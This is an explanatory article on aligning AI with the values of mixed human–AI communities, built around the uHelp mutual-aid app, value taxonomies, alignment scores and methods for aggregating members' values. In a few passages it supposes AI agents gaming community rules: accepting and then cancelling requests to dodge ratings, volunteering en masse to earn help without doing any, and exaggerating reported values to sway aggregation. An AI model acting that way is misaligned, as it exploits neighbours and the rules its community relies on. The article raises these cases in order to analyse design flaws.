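# Aligning AI with human values in communities of people and artificial agents

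## What does it mean to align AI with the values of a community?

Value alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act according to human values. The familiar version concerns a single system, such as a chatbot that should do what its user or developer wants. Aligning AI with the values of a community is a wider problem, concerning groups in which people and AI systems interact under shared rules. It covers both how each system acts and how well the whole group does by standards its members hold, such as fairness. Most of the formal work comes from research on multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies how many programs, or programs and people, interact.

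### A mutual-aid community

uHelp is a phone app through which people ask friends and neighbours for everyday help: fetching a child from school, bringing medicine to someone ill in bed, lending chairs for a party. A team at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona built it, and Osman, Rosell and colleagues (2023), in *uHelp*, set out how a request travels. Say that Ana is running late and needs someone to fetch her son. She enters the place and time, the least trust she will accept in a helper, and how far the request may go: to friends only, or to friends of friends as well. The app then passes the request from phone to phone. It treats trust along a chain of friends as equal to the weakest link, so if Ana trusts Biel at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Biel trusts Carla at 0.6, Ana's trust in Carla by way of Biel comes to 0.6. A request with a threshold of 0.7 would reach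 Biel and stop there. Those who receive it may volunteer or decline, and may change their minds until a deadline. Ana picks one volunteer. Afterwards she can rate him, which changes her own trust in him for similar tasks but nobody else's.

The team designed uHelp with a federation of single-parent families in Catalonia. Eighteen parents commented on the idea at the start, and volunteers later used the app for a month. The parents liked searching by trust because they no longer had to hand-pick a WhatsApp group for each request, but they struggled to see how requests spread. The trial mainly suggested that the interface needed to be clearer, so uHelp is more useful as a worked example than as evidence of how such communities fare.

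The AI in uHelp only searches for volunteers. Suppose some members let software do more of the work. Ana has a program that checks her calendar, sends out a request when two appointments clash, and chooses from the volunteers. Biel has one that answers requests for him and fits the jobs into his week. Other members still use the app themselves.

An *agent* is a person or program that chooses its own actions, so Ana and Biel are agents and their programs are AI agents. A *principal* is the person or organisation that an AI agent acts for and that is responsible for what it does. If Biel's program accepts a school run and nobody turns up, Ana will blame Biel. People and AI agents who interact under shared rules form a *mixed community*. Many papers call this a *sociotechnical system*.

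A *norm* is a shared rule or expectation about what members must, may or must not do. Members can usually break it, but they face a penalty if they do. In uHelp, a volunteer whom a neighbour has picked ought to turn up, though the software doesn't force him to. A *sanction* is a reward or penalty for keeping or breaking a norm, and the sanction for not turning up is a bad rating. This penalty is mild, since its main effect is that fewer of Ana's requests reach him, which he may not mind. He can also avoid it by cancelling beforehand, because the request then closes without reaching the rating step, and Ana can only lower her trust in him by hand. That may be enough among friends, but an AI agent could exploit the gap by accepting every request and cancelling the inconvenient ones, with no effort from its principal. Some other rules in the app can't be broken. For example, nobody can rate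 a volunteer while the task is still under way, because the software offers no way to do so, and this rule therefore needs no sanction.

An *institution* is a lasting arrangement that sets norms, decides disputed cases and enforces the result. uHelp has some of these features. Its designers fixed the deadlines and the order of steps, and the software enforces them, but Osman and colleagues describe no body to which a volunteer could appeal an unjust rating. In *Understanding Help as a Commons*, Poblet and Sierra treat help itself as a resource that members produce and share. They compare the app with Elinor Ostrom's design principles for how communities can manage shared resources well.

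### What values are

A *value* is an abstract standard, such as fairness, by which people judge actions and states of the world. One of the most widely used accounts is by the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) discusses alongside its own. Schwartz defines a value as a belief about desirable ends or ways of behaving that holds across situations, guides people in choosing and judging actions, and is ranked among the person's other values. He asked people to rate how important each value was as a guiding principle in their lives. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) describes his scale, which runs from −1 for a value the person opposes, through 0 for one that does not matter, up to 7. Schwartz identifies ten basic values and holds that people everywhere share them but rank them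 differently. Power and achievement, which serve the self, may conflict with benevolence and universalism, which serve others. A *value system* is the set of values that a person or group holds, together with the importance given to each.

*Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) accepts this theory as a starting point but finds its values too abstract to connect directly with behaviour. Two people may both appeal to the good of the community yet disagree about a polluting factory, one defending it for its jobs and the other attacking it for its pollution.

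The designers of uHelp had the same difficulty with fairness. The single parents they met with understood it as balanced give and take, and did not want greedy members who kept asking for help and never offered it. When the researchers later discussed the app with a community that supports older people, they found that give and take went against that group's values. The group wanted its older members to feel free to ask without ever volunteering, and took fairness to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. The parents might therefore adopt the norm "Members may not ask for more help than they offer" in the name of fairness, while the second group would reject it for the same reason.

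Osman and d'Inverno conclude that values should come from the people concerned, with no fixed list. They tie each value to conditions that a program can check, in a structure they call a value taxonomy. Their view partly conflicts with Schwartz's, in which the set of values stays the same and only the ranking varies. In their fieldwork, they found that firefighters in Costa Rica and Catalonia had categorically different values, which gives their view some support. A defender of Schwartz could reply that such groups share the same abstract values but differ in what they think those values require. Either way, a programmer cannot determine what an agent should do from the word "fairness" alone.

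### The usual question and the wider one

Researchers broadly agree that value alignment means autonomous systems should act in line with people and their values, but they agree on little beyond that. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions were diverse and often shallow, and that some papers gave none. Some authors mean that a machine's objective function, the quantity it tries to maximise, should match a person's. Others state a broad goal with little direction for reaching it, and one group writes about which norms to prefer.

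On that reading, the usual question about Biel's AI agent would be whether it accepts the jobs Biel would want and turns down the rest. Osman and d'Inverno ask more broadly whether a system's own behaviour accords with human values, and whether the behaviour it enables in a community of people and artificial agents does too.

The search in uHelp shows why the second half matters. Neighbours do the tasks themselves, such as picking up a child, so the search affects the neighbourhood almost entirely by influencing who hears of a request and therefore who helps whom. Judging only the search's own conduct would miss most of that effect. AI agents would add similar effects. If Ana's agent takes the first acceptable offer and Biel's agent answers within a second, neighbours who read their messages after work will seldom get a chance to help, even though each agent serves its own user well.

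Tzeng and Dignum make a similar distinction between a micro level, at which an AI's decisions should follow an individual's ranking of values, and a macro level, at which the aim is to shape collective behaviour and norms. They argue that aligning single agents is insufficient where people's values differ and conflict, and that multi-agent systems are the right framework because their agents can reason about each other's values and negotiate. Their position paper relies on examples, such as a city plan over which residents, developers and advocacy groups disagree. It is hard to dispute that aligning single agents is insufficient, since an assistant perfectly loyal to the developer would not settle what the developer owes the residents. But examples alone cannot show whether research on multi-agent systems can supply what is missing.

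McKinlay and colleagues also come close to the wider question by defining value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents, which includes balancing the conflicting demands that different groups' values create. A developer could not complete such a process before release.

### Conduct, norms and the state of the community

People can use a value such as fairness to judge one agent's conduct, the community's norms, or the state the community ends up in. Whether Biel's agent keeps its promises is a matter of conduct, which Biel or the agent's developer can correct. Whether members may ask for help only as often as they give it is a matter of norms, which the community or an institution has to change. Whether the same four people do all the school runs is a matter of the community's state, which people can change only by changing conduct or norms.

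Osman and d'Inverno count an action as aligned with a value if the resulting state of the world upholds that value. They then apply the same judgment to whatever produced the action, whether a norm, a personal belief or some mixture. This helps in practice because outsiders can often observe an outcome more easily than a motive. But an outcome is reliable evidence of alignment only if the action accounts for it, and in a community many other people's actions also contribute.

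In their own example, the parents insist on give and take, and the app measures what a member has given by how many times neighbours have picked her to help. Some members volunteer repeatedly but are never picked, so the app stops them from asking for help. No member has behaved badly, since the unlucky ones offered and the others chose helpers they trusted. The purpose behind the norm was also fair. Willing people still cannot get help, and it would be a mistake to blame the members' conduct for this outcome when the fault lies in how the norm measures giving.

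Osman and d'Inverno propose to fix this by counting offers instead. This may work among people, because a person who offers help has to consider that a neighbour may accept. It could fail with AI agents. An agent can volunteer for every request in the neighbourhood and withdraw before the deadline, and if the app counts those offers, the agent's principal earns the right to ask for help without doing anything. The rule is reasonable and no one has broken it, so this time the fault lies in the agent's conduct.

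A community's overall state can also be fair when no norm keeps it fair, or when one member acts unfairly. Neighbours may share the work evenly with no norm about it, simply because they are free on different days, and a few changes in working hours could end that. Or one member among forty generous neighbours may take and never give. His conduct is unfair by the parents' standard but barely changes the state of the community, so a check on the overall state would miss him until others began to copy him.

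### Where the idea comes from

The focus on norms comes from research on multi-agent systems. Osman (2025) explains in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* that researchers who study the alignment of a single agent tend to look at how it makes decisions, while those who study a group look at its norms, because norms are the traditional means of steering organisations and communities. Early work mostly guided artificial agents by utility, norms, or the agents' beliefs, goals and intentions. Researchers later began to use values as a standard for choosing among norms.

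The computer scientist Stuart Russell helped prompt work on value alignment. In *Human Compatible* (2019), which Osman quotes, he called on the field to stop pursuing pure intelligence and to build intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". In *Human Values in Multiagent Systems* (2023), Osman and d'Inverno used nearly the same words to describe the challenge of making a computational system's own reasoning and behaviour accord with human values. Their 2024 work added the behaviour that a system enables among others. This makes alignment much harder to prove, because a proof about a program does not guarantee that others will follow norms they remain free to break.

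Osman has since proposed a more demanding goal, *value-aware AI*. A value-aware system identifies and understands a human's value system, abides by it, and explains its own behaviour and that of others in terms of it. To meet this definition, Biel's agent would have to work out that he ranks time with his family above a reputation for helpfulness, turn down Sunday requests for that reason, and be able to explain the reason to a neighbour who asks. Repeating what he did last spring would not be enough, even if it satisfied him for months.

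The definition mentions one human's value system. For a community, Osman adds, the AI must either combine the members' value systems into one or help the members agree on one. Osman thinks research on combining value systems is only starting to gain ground and research on explanation remains underdeveloped. Practical work so far includes a system that Osman's group is developing with doctors at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. It gives medical staff feedback on how well an action they are considering fits the four basic values of medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice.

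## How can a value be stated so that behaviour can be checked against it?

A program cannot observe fairness, but it can count how often Ana has asked her neighbours for help and how often she has offered it. Someone has to decide whether those counts capture what the neighbours mean by fairness. Earlier work on values in AI mostly left out this link between a value and what a program can measure, and represented values as bare labels or as goals. Osman and d'Inverno designed their value taxonomy to provide the link, and to their knowledge it is the first formal model of values to do so.

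### From a word to a checkable property

A value taxonomy is a set of nodes with arrows between them. Some nodes are labels for abstract ideas, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity". Others are *properties*, conditions that a program can check in the world, such as "this member has offered help more often than she has asked for it". Each arrow runs from a more general idea to a more specific one, and no path of arrows leads back to its start, so the taxonomy is a directed acyclic graph. An idea may sit under several others at once, as equal treatment sits under both social justice and equality. Properties appear only at the bottom.

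In uHelp, fairness is at the top. Below it are balanced give and take, which the single parents wanted, and a balanced division of labour, which suited the volunteers who help older people. Give and take has two properties. One compares a member's requests with her offers, and the other compares her requests with the number of times neighbours picked her. Division of labour has one property, which requires the split of jobs among volunteers to differ from an equal split by less than a set amount. Engineers can measure that difference in several ways, for instance by how much work would have to move between volunteers to make the shares equal.

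The taxonomy also contains the idea of fair reward but has no property under it. Osman and d'Inverno accept that some ideas may stay abstract for a while, though no program can check them until someone adds a property. They expect members to agree on the ideas and engineers to write the properties. A member could therefore take part in every discussion of fairness without ever seeing the property used to check whether she has acted fairly.

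### Importance and context

Each node can also have an importance, which ranges from −1 to 1 in the paper's examples. At 1 the idea matters as much as possible to the group, at 0 it does not matter, and below 0 the group opposes it. People find it hard to rate every node, so they rate a few and an algorithm works out the rest. The algorithm has to keep the numbers coherent, which means that a node's importance must follow from those of the nodes directly below it.

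Osman and d'Inverno set three conditions for this calculation: the order of the lower nodes makes no difference, the node above has the same importance as the lower nodes if they are all equal, and raising the importance of a lower node never reduces that of the node above. A node's importance must therefore lie between that of the least and most important nodes below it. If all the lower nodes were reduced to the level of the least important one, the node above would have that importance too. Since the reduction cannot have raised it, it was at least that important before. Raising all the lower nodes to the level of the most important one gives the upper limit in the same way. These conditions lead to some form of average, and they choose the ordinary one.

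Working downwards is less certain. If a group says only that fairness has an importance of 0.6, the two ideas below it might both score 0.6, or one might score 1 and the other 0.2. Both pairs average 0.6, but they describe groups with different priorities.

Importance also depends on context, so two communities can use the same graph with different numbers. In the paper's illustration, the group that helps older people gives both give-and-take properties an importance of 0 and the equal-split property 0.9. The group ignores any property set to 0, but the property stays in the graph for other groups. The single parents then see the equal-split property, like it, and settle on 0.7 for it, 0.8 for requests against offers, and 0 for requests against times picked. Osman and d'Inverno depart from Schwartz's definition on one point, by letting the meaning of a value change with context.

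### The alignment score

The taxonomy gives a way to score an agent, a set of norms or a whole community. For each property, someone works out how far the behaviour satisfies it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is then:

alignment = (sum of importance × satisfaction over all properties) ÷ (number of properties)

Osman and d'Inverno apply this to an imaginary mutual-aid community. Its norms spread the work almost evenly, so the equal-split property has a satisfaction of 0.9. Its incentives to volunteer work less well, so the requests-against-offers property has a satisfaction of 0.5. The equal-split property has an importance of 0.5, and the requests-against-offers property has an importance of 1. The sum of the satisfactions, weighted by importance, is 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, and dividing it by the number of properties, two, gives 0.475.

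A reader would probably take 0.475 to mean that the community is a little less than halfway to fairness. But a community that satisfied both properties perfectly would score only (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75, because the formula divides by the number of properties and not by their total importance. The number of properties is itself ambiguous. By the paper's definition, a context changes the importances and leaves all the nodes in place, so the property with zero importance should still count. The example leaves it out, following a step that the paper describes as optional and mainly useful for display. The choice changes the result considerably:

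| Divide the sum by | Score in the example | Score if every property were fully satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| The two properties in use | 0.475 | 0.75 |
| All three properties, including the one with zero importance | 0.317 | 0.50 |
| Total importance (1.5) | 0.633 | 1.00 |

Dividing by total importance solves both problems, as long as negative importances are counted as positive in the total. The flaw does little harm within one community, because the divisor is the same for every option and so doesn't change their ranking. It matters when comparing communities or setting a pass mark. With the importances in the earlier illustration, the single parents could never score above 0.75, while the group that helps older people could reach 0.9 only because it relies on one property it rates highly.

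Adding the properties together at all creates a more serious problem. Suppose a hospital uses one property for each of the four principles of medical ethics and gives each an importance of 1. One treatment is excellent for the patient's health, avoids harm and uses resources fairly, but she has refused it. Its satisfactions are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so it scores 0.75. Another treatment, which she accepts, satisfies every principle to 0.7 and scores 0.7. Anyone who followed the score would treat the patient against her will. The paper's detailed formulas let satisfaction fall to −1, although the score is defined for a minimum of 0. On that scale the refused treatment could drop to 0.5, but it would still score higher than a treatment that satisfied every principle to 0.45.

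Osman and d'Inverno offer the weighted sum as one simple option, but their general definition leaves open how properties are combined. A designer could instead score each action by its worst property, though improving the other properties would then not raise the score. Another option is to exclude any treatment the patient has refused before scoring the rest. Someone must then decide which properties are absolute, and the taxonomy has no special place to record that decision.

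### A formula printed backwards

The property for give and take, stated in words, is that members do not ask for more help than they offer. But Osman and d'Inverno write it as requests ÷ offers > 1, which is true exactly when a member asks for more than she offers. Their formula for the degree of satisfaction has the same reversal, so a higher ratio of requests to offers gives a higher degree of satisfaction.

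Suppose Carla has asked for help ten times and offered it twice. Her ratio is 5, and if 5 is the highest ratio the designers allow for, her satisfaction is 1, the best possible. Biel has offered help ten times and asked for it twice, so his ratio is 0.2 and his satisfaction is −0.8. The single parents were worried about members like Carla, but a program using the printed formula would rate her as perfectly fair.

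*A computational framework of human values for ethical AI* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023) contains the same inequality, as does the conference paper a year later. The worked example could not reveal the problem because it starts from a satisfaction of 0.5 and never calculates that figure from anyone's requests and offers. Checking the rest of the model would not reveal it either, because the graph is well formed, the importances are coherent and the score falls within its range.

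Inverting the fraction would not fully fix the property. The score would then keep rising as a member gave more help, so the member rated fairest would be someone who helps constantly and hardly ever asks for help, which few people would call balanced. Engineers could catch both faults by testing the property on a few members whose behaviour everyone already judges the same way.

### Learning what values mean from people

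Engineers could also start from such judgments and use a program to search for a formula that fits them. Choosing a formula means choosing how to define the value. Osman points out that economists have several rival formulas for income inequality alone, including the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index.

The team working with Hospital del Mar is collecting patient cases. Each case describes a patient's condition, an action by the medical staff and how the condition changed afterwards. Doctors mark whether the action promotes, demotes or does not affect each of the four principles. An evolutionary algorithm then looks for the formula that best matches the marks for each principle, by repeatedly varying candidate formulas and keeping the better ones. It would discard a formula with its sign reversed early on, because that formula would disagree with most of the marks.

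Osman describes the marking as still under way and gives no results. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols*, propose an algorithm that would first learn the definitions of the principles implicit in clinicians' judgments, then compare the possible actions for a given patient, and finally build a protocol from the actions that fit all the principles best. The learnt formulas should be judged by whether they agree with doctors on cases the algorithm has not seen, because a formula can fit its training cases for the wrong reason. If most of the patients who refused treatment in the collection were over eighty, the algorithm might learn to recognise autonomy by age. The marks also come from doctors, although the principle of autonomy sometimes protects patients from their doctors.

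The group's feedback tool for medical staff would connect to the system that the hospital's patients and staff use to choose a level of intervention together, according to the *Medical Protocols* page of VALAWAI, the European project that funds the work. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field* that such feedback could help staff judge when to break a protocol and help medical boards judge when to revise one.

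Other researchers have since turned the same four principles into tests for language models. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) labels clinical choices much as the hospital's doctors do, and pairs choices that favour different principles. If one choice promotes autonomy and the other beneficence, picking between them gives some evidence of which principle the chooser considers more important. The hospital study is instead meant to find out what each principle means.

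*MedConstBench* (2026) has a panel of AI judges rate a model's answer from 0 to 2 on twelve criteria, such as whether it attends to vulnerable groups. It averages the ratings within each of the four principles, then averages the four results into one score. This is close to a small value taxonomy with equal importances, except that the criteria are sentences that a judge interprets rather than conditions that a program computes. It also has the weakness of averaging, since an answer with full marks on three principles and none on the fourth still gets three quarters of the top score.

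Osman's group is applying a similar approach to training firefighters, but the aim is partly to change people. Fire departments supplied lists of their values, and recruits arrive with their own. Osman suggests that practising in simulations could bring recruits closer to their department's values. This work is also ongoing, with no reported results. It also assumes that the department's values should prevail, which is easier to accept for an emergency service than for a neighbourhood.

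### The case for thicker models of value

All of this work assumes that people can turn a value into conditions or criteria without losing what they care about. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, a paper on aligning AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that the two main ways of representing values are too thin to do this.

One way to state a value is to record people's preferences, meaning which options they choose or rank higher. Developers train chatbots and recommender systems on such data. A recorded preference doesn't include the reason for the choice, so a person who scrolls through a feed for three hours because she enjoys it leaves the same record as one who cannot stop. If two groups disagree about free speech, their preferences look like different tastes, although each side has arguments that the other could answer.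 Economists have tried to correct for this by leaving out choices made under addiction or with poor information. Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding what to leave out already requires a view of what is good for people, which the preferences can't supply.

The other way is to write values down in ordinary language, as AI companies do in the principles they give their chatbots. *Full-Stack Alignment* gives the example of a chatbot instructed to be helpful. A student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It might supply them so that the student passes, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The word "helpful" does not determine which it should do, and the chatbot may not make the same choice next time. People can also write political slogans as if they were values, and these may show which side people are on more clearly than what they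 value.

Edelman and colleagues call their alternative *thick models of value*. The term comes from philosophy and anthropology, where a thick description of an action includes its meaning and social setting. A thick model restricts what can count as a value without deciding which values are right, much as grammar restricts what counts as a sentence without deciding what anyone says. For example, it might count something as a value only if people care about it for its own sake and not only as a means to something else, and as a norm only if a community practises it.

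Their main example is moral graph elicitation, which one of them, Oliver Klingefjord, developed with others. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. Some who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" came to say that they would look for chances for her to talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge which values are wiser to follow in that situation, and the researchers link those judgments into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win.

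That is good evidence that people accept the method, but weaker evidence about behaviour, because the method ends with a set of values. Producing or choosing the chatbot's answers is a separate step. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as "Still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

The taxonomy has more structure than a list of preferences or a written principle, so this criticism applies mainly to its properties. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes how a user's wish for meaningful connection is replaced by a count of daily active users once a platform has to measure it. A count of offers could replace generosity in the same way. For example, a mother in uHelp might spend four months in treatment for cancer, asking for help every week and offering none. Even with its sign corrected, the give-and-take property would put her in the same class as a greedy member,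 though surely none of the other parents would. An arrow in the taxonomy can record that give and take is one form of fairness, but not why the parents wanted it, which was to discourage people who could help and chose not to.

### How alignment research defines values

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how common thin accounts of value are. They started from four highly cited papers on training AI with human feedback, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept 94 that dealt seriously with value alignment. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered a list of questions about it.

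A review found that 79% of the papers it covered neither defined nor described values, which fits McKinlay and colleagues' finding that definitions in the field are often shallow or missing. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% based values on principles. Most papers (90%) treated values as measurable, and 91% did not say which group of people held the values. The reviewers judged that 66% gave a thin account of values and 3% a thick one.

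Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Pairs of readers agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, and 75.1% of the time on whether it defined values. They agreed only 52.8% of the time on thin versus thick, so the 66% and 3% are rough impressions at best. The four starting papers all concern training from human feedback, mostly in the form of preferences, so papers that cite them were likely to use preferences too. The review therefore describes the best-known approach to training language models up to 2024, and it cannot show how researchers who study multi-agent systems treat values.

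Smart and colleagues were also concerned about how little the field consults people. Some papers replaced human raters with language models or simulated people, because human judgment was slow, expensive or unreliable. When papers reported how many people rated a model's answers, the number was usually below 100, though one project had 13,000. They report that 29 of the 94 papers gave a number, but also that 77% of those with human raters gave none. These figures conflict, because even if all 94 papers had used human raters, only about 22 would have given a number. The percentages may count readers' answers rather than papers. Either way, most of the papers did not report how many people rated the answers.

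### The formalists' reply

A defender of formal models could answer that these objections concern badly chosen properties rather than the method. For Osman and d'Inverno, a property can be more than a simple count. Engineers may write it in any logic, including logics of obligation and permission, and may attach it to an action as well as an outcome, so that lying can be wrong whatever it leads to. The give-and-take property could exempt members who are ill. Osman and d'Inverno also leave open the weights and the method of combination. The score uses only the properties, but the taxonomy keeps the abstract labels above them so that people can see what each property is supposed to stand for, argue about it and replace it.

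The defender can also point out that a thick account of a value must still let people judge whether an agent has acted on it. If a community wants to know whether Biel's agent acted fairly last week, it needs some way to tell a fair week from an unfair one. Edelman and colleagues agree with the formalists on this. One of their complaints about plain text is that nobody can verify that a system follows it, and they ask for explicit structures that people can inspect.

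This reply defends the model better than it defends the systems that people are likely to build with it. An exemption for illness helps only if the app has data on who is ill. uHelp records requests, offers and ratings, and its members might well refuse to share more. A richer logic would not supply the missing information, and the choices that Osman and d'Inverno leave open are the ones that caused trouble in their own example. One practical advantage of stating a value formally is that mistakes are easier to find. Anyone who tries the written give-and-take property on Carla and Biel can see that it is wrong, whereas a chatbot told to "be fair" could make the same mistake for months before anyone found a pattern in its answers.

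## Whose values count when members disagree?

Members of a community can agree on how to check a value and still disagree about how much it matters. Suppose five uHelp members rate the importance of balanced give and take on the taxonomy's scale from −1 to 1. Four answer 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the fifth, Dario, answers 0.1. If an AI agent matches volunteers with requests for all five, its designers need either a single rating for the group or a method that doesn't require one. Combining several members' values or preferences into one for the group is called *aggregation*.

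### One number for five people

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, look for the value that lies closest to everyone's at once. They take a candidate value x, measure its distance from each member's own value, raise every distance to a power p, and add up the results:

total = w₁ × |v₁ − x|^p + w₂ × |v₂ − x|^p + … + wₙ × |vₙ − x|^p

Here v₁ is the first member's value and w₁ is that member's weight in the decision. The group's value is the x that minimizes the total. This method is called ℓp-regression. In the uHelp example, every weight is 1.

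With p = 1, the answer is the median, 0.8. Moving x slightly in either direction would bring it closer to two members but further from three. With p = 2, squaring gives large distances more weight, and the answer is the mean, 0.68. As p goes to infinity, the largest distance outweighs all the others combined, so the answer is the point that minimizes it, which is 0.5, midway between 0.9 and 0.1.

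| Power p | Group's value | Sum of the five distances | Distance from Dario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (median) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 2 (mean) | 0.68 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| Infinity (midpoint of the extremes) | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 the utilitarian choice, because it gives the greatest total welfare, and p = ∞ the egalitarian choice, because it favours the worst-off member, as the philosopher John Rawls recommended. The mean (p = 2) is a compromise between them. These labels depend on how distance relates to welfare. The median (p = 1) gives the greatest total welfare only if a disagreement of 0.2 is twice as bad as one of 0.1. If larger disagreements are more than proportionally worse, a utilitarian should prefer the mean or a higher value of p.

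Dario has almost no influence under the median. He could have answered −1, or 0.7, and the group's value would still be 0.8. Under the mean he has a fifth of the influence. Under the egalitarian rule he counts for as much as the other four together, and he would count for as much as the others even if there were four hundred of them. Whether he deserves this protection depends on facts that aren't in the formula. He may be too ill to help anyone, or he may be the greedy member the parents wanted to discourage.

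Members can also gain by exaggerating under the egalitarian rule. If Dario claims an importance of −0.7, the midpoint between his answer and 0.9 falls to 0.1, which is the result he wants. Exaggerating doesn't help him under the median and helps only partly under the mean, where even an answer of −1 lowers the group's value only to 0.46. A community that lets AI agents report their principals' values should expect some agents to discover that exaggerating can work.

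### Georgia and Czechia decide for Europe

Lera-Leri and colleagues tried the method on 34 countries in the European Values Study, a large survey. They compared two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and measured a country's preference for religiosity by the share of its people who called religion important. They also estimated how each country judged divorce and adoption by same-sex couples in light of each value. They meant this as an illustration, not a finding about Europe.

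When countries are weighted by population, p = 1 gives religiosity a score of 0.444, so Europe prefers permissiveness. The egalitarian rule, applied to the same opinions, gives 0.580, so Europe prefers religiosity. The verdict on adoption also changes, from slight approval to disapproval under both values.

The score of 0.580 is midway between Georgia's 0.94 and Czechia's 0.22. The figures for the other 32 countries could fall anywhere between those two without changing the score. Population has no effect either, because the weights drop out of the formula at infinity. Each country's figure is already an average over its citizens, so the rule protects unusual countries but not unusual people.

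Even a decision-maker who knows which principle she wants may have trouble choosing the power p. The method combines judgements of actions separately from preferences among values, and the same power can have different effects in the two steps. In the population-weighted case, p = 2.5 gives a result closer to the egalitarian one for the judgements but slightly closer to the utilitarian one for the preferences. Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore suggest plotting the results for many powers before choosing. Lera Leri et al. (2024), in *Aggregating Value Systems for Decision Support*, repeat the approach with a second set of data, from a public consultation method called Participatory Value Evaluation. *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus* (2024) instead proposes computing a consensus that balances several powers, though someone still has to decide that the principles deserve equal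 treatment. It uses new weights because earlier attempts at such a balance leaned heavily towards p = 1.

### Combining values first or people first

Communities usually care about more than one value, so the order of the calculation can affect the result. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to calculate a group's overall preference. Each person can first combine her own values into a single verdict, and the group then combines the verdicts. Or the group can first settle its position on each value and then combine those positions.

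Suppose uHelp's members consider replacing its trust-based search with a rota. Ana thinks a rota would be fairer (0.8) but less safe, because a near-stranger might fetch her son (−0.6). Biel, who works the longest hours, thinks it would be less fair (−0.6) but safer, because someone would always be on duty (0.8). Neither will accept that a gain in one value makes up for a loss in the other, so each judges the rota by its lower score.

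If they combine values first, Ana's and Biel's verdicts are both −0.6, and the group rejects the rota. If they combine people first, fairness and safety each average 0.1. The lower score is therefore also 0.1, so the group adopts a rota that both members oppose.

Sierra and colleagues point out that plain averages remove the conflict between the two routes, which would both give 0.1 here. But this works only if everybody gives the values the same importance. Suppose Ana cares only about fairness and Biel only about safety. Each then rates the rota at 0.8 overall. Averaging over people first gives each value an importance of 0.5 and a score of 0.1. The group's result is therefore 0.1, which makes it look as if Ana and Biel barely want the rota, although both strongly want it.

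ℓp-regression combines people first, so it can hide agreement or opposition in this way. Combining values first keeps each person's trade-offs and refusals intact, which makes it the safer route for a single decision. Its disadvantage is that it produces no group position on fairness or safety, and members may want one to discuss or to apply to the next proposal.

### More than one value system

The value calculated for a group may not match the value of any member. For example, the egalitarian result for the five uHelp members is 0.5, which differs from each member's own value by at least 0.2. Some researchers therefore look for several value systems within one society.

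Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, assume that people in a society agree on what its values mean but differ in how they rank them. Their algorithm starts by guessing several sets of weights for how important each value is. It assigns each person to the set that best predicts that person's choices, adjusts each set to fit the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps. Occasional random changes help it escape poor solutions. The researchers want the sets to predict people's choices well and to differ enough from one another to justify having more than one.

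They tested it on 388 Swiss rail travellers, each of whom had chosen between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains. The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: saving time, saving money and comfort. One value system for everybody, based almost entirely on comfort, matched 80.7% of an average traveller's choices. Two systems raised this to 81.5%, and three to 84.5%.

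With three systems, about 262 travellers were in a comfort group, 88 in a group that mainly valued time and 38 in a group that valued low cost. The algorithm had no information about trip purpose, but business travel was more than twice as common in the time group as on average, and shopping trips were nearly twice as common in the cost group. This suggests that the groups reflect real differences between the travellers.

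The gain in accuracy is small, though, and the meaning of "comfort" is uncertain. The researchers counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of cases where a route was better on only one of these, they let the algorithm decide, and they suspect that its decisions were fitted to the travellers' choices. "Comfort" may therefore partly mean whatever most travellers preferred. The travellers themselves did not say what the values meant. The researchers also did not test their assumption that a society shares its meanings, and it would fail for the parents and older people who understood fairness differently.

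A sequel, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to behaviour that unfolds over many steps. The algorithm also learns how an agent should act for each group, while members continue to compare new examples of behaviour. All the members in these tests were simulated. In a firefighting task, 15 agents held five different value systems, which ranked professional practice against saving lives no matter what. The algorithm found four groups in 80% of runs and five in the rest, and it matched 96.8% of the agents' comparisons, against 92.2% for the best competing method. In a driving task, it reduced 14 value systems to between four and six and matched 90.8% of comparisons, against 89.0%. The researchers could check the results because they knew the agents' true values,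 which is impossible with people, whose values may also be less stable than those of simulated agents.

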